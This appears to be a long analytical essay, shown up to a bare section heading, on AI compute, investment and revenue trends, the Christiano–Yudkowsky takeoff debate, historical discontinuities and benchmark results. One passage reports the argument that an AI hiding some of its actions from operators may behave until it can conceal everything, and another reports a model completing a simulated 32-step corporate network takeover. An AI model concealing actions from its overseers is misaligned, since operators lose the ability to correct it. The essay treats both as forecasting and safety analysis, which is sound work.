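More is known about how much computing power the companies have in total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, growing roughly fourfold a year. The world's total has grown more slowly, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's chip data.

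OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore been taking a growing share of the world's working AI compute, and had 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Google, Meta and xAI want the same chips, so the limit would probably come sooner.

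Growth in the world's compute capacity may already be slowing. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the past year's growth at 2.6-fold, compared with the older figure of 3.3-fold. This is weak evidence, because the older figure may have a slightly different basis. Over the same year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Epoch's measure of that capacity includes memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic, because both limit how fast an agent can work through a long task. Counting only arithmetic would understate how much more agent work the newest chips can do.

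Chip makers can still expand quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power it shipped doubled.

The nearest limit on chip supply is probably the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. In early 2025, Todd judged that TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips, largely by switching over capacity then used for phone chips, but that making 50 times as many would be a huge challenge. If output grew about 70% a year, as fast as the largest buyers' spending, it would reach five times its early-2025 level in early 2028.

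### Electricity

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so capacity tripled each year. Continued tripling would take it to 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and about 460 at the end of 2030, a little less than the average electricity use of the United States.

OpenAI's plans already fall below this trend. The company expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, and more efficient chips would let computing power grow faster. Twelve gigawatts would still equal about a dozen sites the size of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which Epoch AI put at about 946 megawatts in September 2026.

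Such sites need a large grid connection, permits, and equipment with long waiting times. Delays are already reducing what companies can spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

### Data and algorithms

Todd also thought there would be enough data by 2028 for a training run about a thousand times larger than GPT-4's. Companies can produce more data themselves by having a model attempt many problems with checkable answers, then training the next model on the correct solutions. This works for mathematics and programming, but not for work whose quality takes months to judge. A shortage of data would therefore probably slow progress on that kind of work first.

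Algorithms are the hardest input to measure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about 3.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of up to tenfold. The highest published figures, up to 60-fold, describe how quickly the cost of matching a leading model's earlier result falls. Efficiency may improve much more slowly when the goal is to reach a level of ability for the first time.

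The table shows what would happen to effective compute if growth in training compute fell from fivefold to twofold a year while algorithms kept improving at the same rate. The last column compares growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute before | Effective compute after | Loss of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 6-fold | 34% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 20-fold | 23% |
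| 60-fold | 300-fold | 120-fold | 16% |

Fast algorithmic progress would soften the effect of a compute slowdown, but only if that progress doesn't depend on compute. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the loss is 57% in every row. The loss therefore depends more on whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms without running ever more experiments than on which estimate of past progress is right.

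### Capital spending carried forward to 2030

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta make most of the investment in chips, buildings and electricity for AI. Their capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times, and they plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026.

The four companies' spending had not slowed by autumn. Fitzgerald puts it at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, and puts their latest guidance for the year at $720 billion to $740 billion. They had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, about the same as in the third.

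The table extends the 77% growth from 2025 to 2026 through the end of the decade. Epoch AI notes that $1 trillion is about 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of world output. The shares below assume a US economy of $33 trillion and a world economy of $110 trillion in 2026, both growing 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Share of US GDP | Share of world output |
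|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 410 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 2026 | 725 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 2027 | 1,280 | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| 2028 | 2,270 | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| 2029 | 4,010 | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| 2030 | 7,090 | 17.7% | 5.3% |

If the trend continued, by 2030 four companies would be investing about as much as the whole US private sector normally does, including housing. Growth in their investment has to slow before then, and the companies' cash gives a better idea of when.

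According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre owners could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash their businesses generate before investment. That implies they would generate about $1 trillion. If this grew 20% a year, it would reach $1.2 trillion in 2028, and the companies would have to find nearly $1.1 trillion elsewhere to keep their spending on trend. In 2029 they would need about $2.6 trillion.

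Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects them to add $400 billion of debt in 2027. Staying on the trend in 2028 would take more than $1 trillion, so spending is most likely to fall below the trend that year. If the companies' cash grew 50% a year instead, the 2028 shortfall would be about $770 billion, and they might stay on the trend until 2029. Bank of America's upper forecast for 2027 is already below the trend.

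The AI companies' own spending points to the same year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, and estimates that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, the two companies would together spend about $1.1 trillion in 2028 and $3.9 trillion in 2029.

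Compute would keep growing even if spending on it levelled off. Epoch AI expects no "wall" in 2029, because companies would keep buying chips and the chips would keep improving. Suppose the world's stock of computing power has just tripled in a year, spending then stays flat, and each year's chips offer 30% more computing power for the money. If no old chips are retired, the stock grows about 1.9-fold in the next year, then 1.6-fold, then 1.5-fold. Within two or three years, compute growth would contribute much less to AI progress, but progress would continue.

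### Revenue and borrowing

The strongest argument that growth can continue despite these limits is that AI revenue is growing faster than AI companies expected. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic and OpenAI both expected slower revenue growth in 2026 than their past trends implied. But Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of that year. The French site Clubic reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned capacity for tenfold annual growth, but the actual rate was closer to 80-fold.

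Todd thought that pace was unlikely to last because there wasn't enough compute to serve the customers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $47 billion by May, and Reuters, citing a source, reported more than $65 billion by the end of July. These figures imply growth of about four- to sevenfold a year, depending on the exact dates, which is still very fast but far below the peak.

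Compute has remained scarce as revenue has grown, which gives companies good reason to keep building capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, was growing much faster than supply.

Revenue would still have to grow enormously to support the trend. In September 2026, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, which would bring the two companies' combined total to around $135 billion. If that total tripled each year, it would reach about $1.2 trillion in autumn 2028, enough to cover their own compute bills on the trend above. A year later it would be $3.6 trillion, or more than 9% of US GDP. AI companies could earn that much only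 if AI were already changing the economy on a very large scale.

Borrowing can let AI companies spend a year or two ahead of their revenue. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, it announced a $50 billion investment in infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the project. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems that Anthropic will lease, with Broadcom covering losses on most of it if Anthropic stops paying. They lent another $15.2 billion for five data centres, with conditional support from Google. Lenders arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue jumped, and Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

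The guarantees make borrowing cheaper. The part of the TPU loan without Broadcom's support pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the rest, though the gap also reflects the order in which lenders are repaid. The guarantees also concentrate risk, because Broadcom and Google profit from the same boom. If demand for AI fell, they would lose sales just as they had to cover other companies' debts.

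By late October, shareholders were less patient than lenders had been. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value in one day, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*. The advertising and retail businesses that pay for much of the spending were slowing, partly because AI products were replacing older ones. Yet Google's cloud sales had more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's had grown 48%. Demand for AI was strong, so investors mainly doubted that AI would ever earn back so much spending.

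### Todd and Ord on what follows

Todd thinks these limits make the years to about 2030 decisive. He argues that powerful AI is most likely to arrive while the resources behind it, including compute and research staff, are growing fastest. He expects growth in both to slow between about 2028 and 2032. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and no company can multiply its staff tenfold every four years for long.

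He sees two main outcomes. Either AI becomes good enough before then to pay for its own expansion and do much of its own research, or progress slows and the chance of a breakthrough in any given year falls. He gives the two roughly even odds, though he said his estimate for the first moved between 30% and 80% from day to day.

The possible slowdown is large enough to support his view. At the recent pace of about 12-fold a year, effective compute grows 500-fold in two and a half years. If compute and algorithms each improved by only 50% a year, the same growth would take nearly eight years.

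The timing is also not very sensitive to errors in estimating how much investors will fund. With spending growing 77% a year, twice as much funding would delay the point where growth slows by only about 15 months. Todd's sharp choice between takeoff and slowdown is less convincing. He allows for mixed cases himself, and because compute would keep growing for several years after spending levelled off, AI could also take over research gradually in the early 2030s.

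The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown sooner, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread about his series on AI and compute. *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason for similar timing. Reasoning models improved quickly because companies put much more compute into reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards correct answers, which had started as a small share of total compute.

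A small part of a total can grow much faster than the total. Suppose reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% of training compute in two years, while total training compute grows fivefold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. After that, its share can only double once more, so its growth must slow to roughly fivefold a year. No such slowdown has appeared yet, so this limit may be weaker than expected or may take effect later.

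### How slower compute would delay long tasks

Whitfill and colleagues estimate what a compute slowdown would do to METR's time horizons. In their model, extra compute helps twice, by allowing larger training runs and by allowing more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. If both uses grow at the same rate, then

growth in horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective training compute rises by 1%, and λ/β is the returns to research. Everything in front of the growth in compute is constant, so halving that growth halves the growth of the horizon.

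To test whether γ is constant, they used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within each family, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. They don't consider this decisive, because they tested only two families and the largest models fell somewhat below the line.

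They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than on the old trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins.

Newer data weaken the first of these forecasts. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a work week in autumn 2026, and a working month is two doublings longer. Even if each doubling took seven months, models would reach a month-long horizon in late 2027, before the slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay progress on longer tasks and on month-long tasks that need high reliability.

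Newer evidence also weakens the model's central assumption that horizons and compute have grown at constant rates. Horizons began to grow faster in 2024, and METR later found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. Horizon growth may still slow when compute growth does, but from a higher starting rate. If compute growth halved, and horizon growth halved with it, METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months, close to the long-run trend.

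Whitfill and colleagues also treat compute for experiments as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out any self-sustaining speed-up in their model. An appendix adds researchers' labour, which makes it possible to estimate how much automated research would have to contribute to make up for slower growth in compute. Suppose labour and compute matter equally for finding algorithms, returns to research are 1, and both inputs have been tripling every year. If growth in compute then halves, to about 1.7-fold a year, effective labour has to grow about 16-fold a year to keep horizons lengthening at the same pace. AI might provide that growth for a year or two if it took over most research tasks, but sustaining it would be much harder.

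METR saw no major bottlenecks for Anthropic over the next year, but Infobae reports that METR is not confident in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The finding also extends only to autumn 2027, before spending growth is likely to slow.

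## Telling a smooth rise from a sudden jump

Even if compute and investment grow steadily, AI's abilities and its effects on the world may not. A small technical improvement could have a very large effect and leave people almost no time to respond. The dispute between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky is largely about how likely this is.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argues that economic growth will steepen visibly before it explodes. He reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. Similarly, he expects that before any AI is very good at improving itself, another will be mediocre at it and will speed up research only a little.

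In his comments on the essay, Yudkowsky accepts that there is nearly always a precursor, if only in hindsight (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). But he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He points out that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo added little to earlier AI methods, yet broke the trend in Go. Similarly, he notes that there was no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of the same ideas and a tenth as many transactions.

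Yudkowsky also expects economic statistics to miss much of the progress. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would barely get it to people sooner, because bureaucracy causes most of the delay. He therefore expects world output to stay on its usual path until an AI can get round such obstacles. An AI's incentives could also change abruptly. One that can conceal only 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to avoid anything they would object to, but it may do such things as soon as it can conceal everything.

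Their main historical example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but nothing close to our technology. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting apes for science or engineering, so a simple change could improve those abilities enormously. Companies do train AI to be useful, so they should find such improvements early. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the chimpanzee to a firm with excellent products and no sales department. The firm's sales would leap once it set one up, but few firms that care about profit would go without one.

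Yudkowsky answers that evolution got from apes to people with fairly few genetic changes. He concludes that some small changes in design must open up many abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across one too.

Christiano's argument is stronger for abilities that companies measure and sell, such as programming, than for abilities that nobody trains for, because companies have a strong incentive to look for easy improvements in what they sell. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

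### The economic test

Christiano proposed a test to tell a smooth rise from a sudden jump. If the rise is smooth, as he expects, world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas world output currently doubles about every 25 years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, checked whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long, which would be equivalent to failing Christiano's test. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. One coincides with the beginning of agriculture, and the records for it are sparse. A failure of Christiano's test would therefore be almost unprecedented, but it wouldn't prove that AI had made a leap.

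A discussion under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows why. Suppose AI can do the same work as people, its output grows by a constant factor each year, and the rest of the economy stays the same size. The table shows the situation at the start of the first one-year doubling.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output compared with the rest of the economy | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
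|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | twice as large | 2.9-fold |
| 3-fold | equal | 2-fold |
| 4-fold | half | 1.5-fold |
| 5-fold | one third | 1.3-fold |

AI's output grows at a constant rate in every row. At threefold growth or less, the economy passes Christiano's test. At fourfold growth it fails, because AI is too small to affect total output until shortly before it dominates. The result therefore depends as much on how fast AI's output grows as on whether that output jumps.

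A comment in the same discussion, evidently by Christiano, raises his probability of failing the test from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that probability is on outcomes close to the boundary. He puts less than 10% on the kind of abrupt change Yudkowsky's side has in mind. He also gives reasons to expect a slower takeoff than this simple model implies, including that people and AI often produce more together than separately.

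Davidson's takeoff model has no sudden jumps, but progress in it can still be fast enough to leave very little warning. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in less than a year, and a 50% chance that it would take less than three years.

The economic test probably won't be settled by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $135 billion, or 0.12% of world output. If we treat that revenue as all of AI's output and assume it grows fivefold each year, the first year in which the economy doubles would begin in spring 2030. If it grows threefold each year instead, that year would begin in late 2032.

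### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a nearer event they disagreed about. They settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance below 8% and reported that Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced experimental models that had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports OpenAI's claim that its model was not built for the contest and worked without tools or internet access. According to a comment under the bet, Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

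He had written beforehand that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he had also warned that the result would be poor evidence about whether progress is continuous, because there was hardly any earlier trend to compare it with and few people had invested in the problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) supports that caution with a closer look at the problems. The five that the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the medal is poor evidence of a sudden jump.

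### Jumps in the history of technology

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in other technologies. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine's record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

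AI Impacts counted jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

| | More than 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

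Twelve of 38 trends is 32%, which AI Impacts treats as a loose upper bound because it chose technologies that it thought likely to contain jumps, and because many of the trends cover centuries. The figure therefore can't be used as the chance of a large jump in AI.

Two base rates from the same data give very different chances that an AI measure will make a large robust jump by 2030. Trends averaged 0.001 such jumps a year, which implies a chance of less than 0.5% for a single AI measure. But 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps, which implies a 25% chance if the measure sets 20 more records by 2030. The first rate is low partly because it averages over long periods in which little happened. The second fits AI poorly because AI records often come only weeks apart, and a few weeks' work is unlikely to produce a century of progress.

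AI improves so fast that a jump equal to a given number of years of progress is much larger than in most fields. METR's time horizon has doubled every six to seven months over the long run. At that rate, ten years of progress would multiply it by at least 100,000. A three-year jump would multiply it by 35 to 64 in one step, taking it from a working day to two or three months of work.

The record within AI is mixed. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that began the deep-learning boom, won a contest in 2012. But Astral Codex Ten agrees with Yudkowsky that AlphaGo was a real discontinuity in Go, and says the same of DeepMind's AlphaFold in predicting the shapes of proteins. All of these are narrow abilities. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of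 AGI* finds no convincing argument for putting the chance of a large jump in AI above the very low rate for technology in general, though it leaves the question open.

### Where the jumps came from

Some of the largest historical jumps came from gradual progress that nobody could use at first. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for 16 years, but they could not compete with ships on that route until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped by more than three centuries of earlier progress, though neither the speed nor the range of aeroplanes had made a similar jump.

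Other jumps were the start of a faster trend. In 1987, a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which a material could conduct electricity without resistance by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 also started a faster trend, though the change was smaller.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example for Yudkowsky's side. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT per unit of weight to twice its power. The first atomic bombs then reached about 4,500 times its power. Grace lists several conditions that may have made this jump possible, including a newly discovered physical effect, a sharp rise in spending, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. AI now attracts spending on that scale, but companies have increased it over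 several years and released products along the way.

Whether an event counts as a jump also depends on the trend you expected. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend in warship size. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and compared with that accelerating trend, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Similarly, someone who expects steady growth in AI could mistake an acceleration for a series of jumps.

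### When steady progress produces sudden scores

A test can also make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has 32 steps and an AI must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p³². The table compares this probability with those for shorter and longer tasks.

| Reliability per step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 128 steps |
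|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 85% | 52% | 8% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% | 28% |

On the 32-step task, raising the AI's reliability at each step from 90% to 99% changes the result from almost certain failure to probable success. Someone who saw only the final result might conclude that the AI had acquired a new ability.

A pass-or-fail test can also mislead about timing, by making steady progress look like a long wait followed by a breakthrough. If the error rate per step starts at 20% and halves every six months, success on the 32-step task goes from 0.1% to 3%, 19%, 44% and 67% over two years. The number of steps the AI can complete half the time roughly doubles every six months, so a measure of task length shows the same progress as a steady exponential.

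In real tasks, unlike in this example, an AI can notice a mistake and go back to fix it. If it learned to fix half of its mistakes, its effective error rate would fall from 10% to 5%, and its success rate on the 32-step task would rise from 3% to 19%, even if it still made as many mistakes at each step. A single new skill, such as checking its own work, can cause a real jump in results on long tasks.

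### The debate about emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this effect in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In simple arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero and the larger ones did much better. The finding caused concern because it suggested that developers could not predict their next model's abilities.

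Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the models improved smoothly with size.

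Later work found that scoring does not explain every sudden jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) could predict some of these thresholds by giving weaker models extra training on a task, which let them forecast whether models trained with up to four times as much compute could do it.

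Some tasks therefore have thresholds, and developers can foresee some of them. How suddenly a model crosses one depends on how much bigger each training run is than the last. A company that trains its next model with ten times as much compute may skip the stage where the ability is only partly there.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, and at first gave access only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at hacking, and many people saw it as a leap.

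The largest estimates come from the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. Anthropic calculated that if a faster trend began with Opus 4.6, the index was rising 4.3 times as fast as before, which amounts to more than eight months of progress in two months. But that trend rests on only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos. If the faster trend began one model earlier, with Opus 4.5, the index was rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. Todd put the gain at about six months of progress in two months.

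Todd also reported outside estimates on Epoch AI's public index that placed Mythos on the existing trend. A reader pointed out that these were converted from Anthropic's own scores, so the two readings are not independent. Both can still be right, because Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index. A model that brought it level with the leaders would be a jump for Anthropic but not for the industry.

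Anthropic later placed Mythos 5.8 points above a trend line that rose 13.6 points a year, so by AI Impacts' method the model arrived about five months early. That is a notable gain for one release, but well short of a three-year discontinuity. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was only one point above the same line.

Todd suspected an unusually large training run, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. He doubted that AI's help with research was the cause, because he thought it had sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

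A hacking test shows the difference between a smooth measure and a pass-or-fail one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. The success rate rose from zero to 30%, while the average number of steps completed rose by 38%.

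This change is sharper than the equal-step model would predict. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply 95% reliability per step and a complete attack in about one attempt in five. An average of 22 would imply about 98% reliability and a complete attack in almost half of attempts. The later steps are probably harder than the early ones, so models averaged a high number of steps for some time before any of them completed the attack.

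Earlier models had also been improving on the range. AISI found that, with a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times the budget raised its average to about 16. That gain was almost as large as the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show how well the models would do against a protected company.

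Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos specifically for hacking, and that the skill came from improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Christiano's argument is weakest for this kind of ability. AISI's earlier results show that precursors existed, but they attracted far less attention.

### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark have risen much more steeply. The benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September.

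The scoring rule magnifies gains in efficiency. On each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the AI takes, and squares the result. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%, and one that takes 1.25 times as many scores 64%, so an eightfold gain in efficiency becomes a 64-fold gain in score. Much of the real improvement also came from models completing levels they had previously failed.

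The rise looks steadier on Epoch's ability scale, where moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%. With the slope set to 1, the best score on that scale rose by about 4.4 units in the four months to July and by 1.4 in the following six weeks, or about one unit a month in both periods. The first figure is uncertain because very low scores depend on a few levels, but there is no clear sign in the data that progress sped up after July.

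Nobody can say how many years of earlier progress this represents, because the benchmark had no earlier trend. Its designers chose games that people found easy and models at the time could not play, so scores were bound to start at the bottom of the S-curve. A fast climb from there is evidence of rapid progress on this kind of task, but it doesn't establish that there was a sudden jump.

The result also depends on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The 62.7% comes from a standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. The extra 37 points came from the harness. A chart that used the standard result for March and the higher one for September would mix the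 change in models with the change in harness.

A better harness, meaning the software around a model, can still produce a real jump in what people can do with AI. If poor software keeps a model from using an ability it already has, improving the software makes that ability available at once, without a new training run. People who track compute or model release dates can easily miss these gains.

### What outsiders see

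AI companies test their models for months before most people can use them. This delay creates apparent jumps only when its length changes. If every model came out four months after it was ready, outsiders would see the same slope as the company's staff, four months later.

Suppose a company's models gain 14 points a year and it normally releases them after two months. It then becomes more cautious and waits eight months, so outsiders see no progress for half a year. When it returns to the two-month delay, outsiders see a jump of at least seven points, slightly larger than the one at Mythos, even though its staff saw steady progress throughout.

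A company improving at the old rate would have to withhold three years of progress to produce a three-year jump. At twice the old rate, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, it would have to withhold 18 months of progress. But other companies would probably release comparable models in the meantime, unless they all held back together.

Internal scores from Anthropic's unreleased models, which Zvi relies on, have already made Mythos look less like a one-off. Staff who saw those scores could recognise an acceleration while outsiders were still debating whether there was one.

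Staged releases have a similar effect. When a company gives a new model to selected organisations first, they see the change before everyone else. If the company later removes restrictions on what the public version may do, ordinary users gain access to new abilities even though the model hasn't changed.

Even with full information, a small gain can have a large effect if it crosses a threshold of usefulness. Suppose a task takes a person four hours. Checking an AI's attempt takes one hour, and if the AI fails, the person has to do the whole task. Delegating then saves time on average only if the AI succeeds more than 25% of the time, so a rise from 20% to 30% would make the tool worth using. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 produces a minor research paper, and the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

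Normal Tech's *AGI is not a milestone* disagrees, arguing that no single level of capability has special significance and that reaching AGI would have no immediate impact. This is fairly convincing for ordinary economic use, because firms differ so much in their tasks, costs and tolerance for error that they would cross their thresholds for using AI at different times. It is less convincing for hacking, where one capable attacker may be enough to cause serious harm, or for Yudkowsky's example of an AI that becomes able to hide everything it does.

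Some thresholds can be seen in advance. Grace points out that anyone who followed the speed of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted a jump in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic, because a ballistic missile can't travel that far without going much faster than any aeroplane. Similarly, people can track AI progress with measures that count partial success, such as the average number of steps a model completes on AISI's network. That average was rising well before any model finished the attack.

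## Judging the pressure on AI laboratories

Gradual progress gives AI laboratories some warning, but the warning helps only if their staff have time to act on it. A laboratory is under pressure when testing and securing a model takes longer than the gap before the next one. If that work takes nine weeks and a new model arrives every seven, the safety team is two weeks behind after the first model and ten weeks behind after the fifth. A six-week pause makes up the delay from three models, but 21 weeks later the team is as far behind as it was before the pause, unless the company hires more testers, speeds up testing or builds models more slowly.

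Outsiders can't see how far behind a safety team is, but they can judge the pressure on a company by how often it releases models, how long it tests them, whether the tests are still informative, whether it loosens its commitments, and how often incidents make it stop work.

### How quickly the lead changes

On Epoch AI's index, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company that spends two extra months testing a finished model can therefore easily lose first place, or miss its chance to take it.

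The count probably overstates how often the best model really changed, because at 15 points a year the frontier moves about two points in seven weeks, less than the three-point interval around a typical score. The count also covers the whole period, so it shows that competition is close but not whether it is getting closer.

Release dates suggest a faster pace in 2026. Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview came two to three months apart, but in September the company released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, according to 9to5Mac and Reuters. The shorter gap exaggerates the change, because the two models belong to different product lines and a minor upgrade needs less testing than a new model.

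Acceleration also makes a short lead more valuable. A company seven weeks behind the leader has a time horizon 24% shorter if horizons double every four months, and 43% shorter if they double every two months. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when AI starts to automate much of AI research, but that the gaps could then widen. A company that got far enough ahead might keep its best models to itself. Public releases would then slow just as the pressure inside the company was greatest.

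### Time and people for testing

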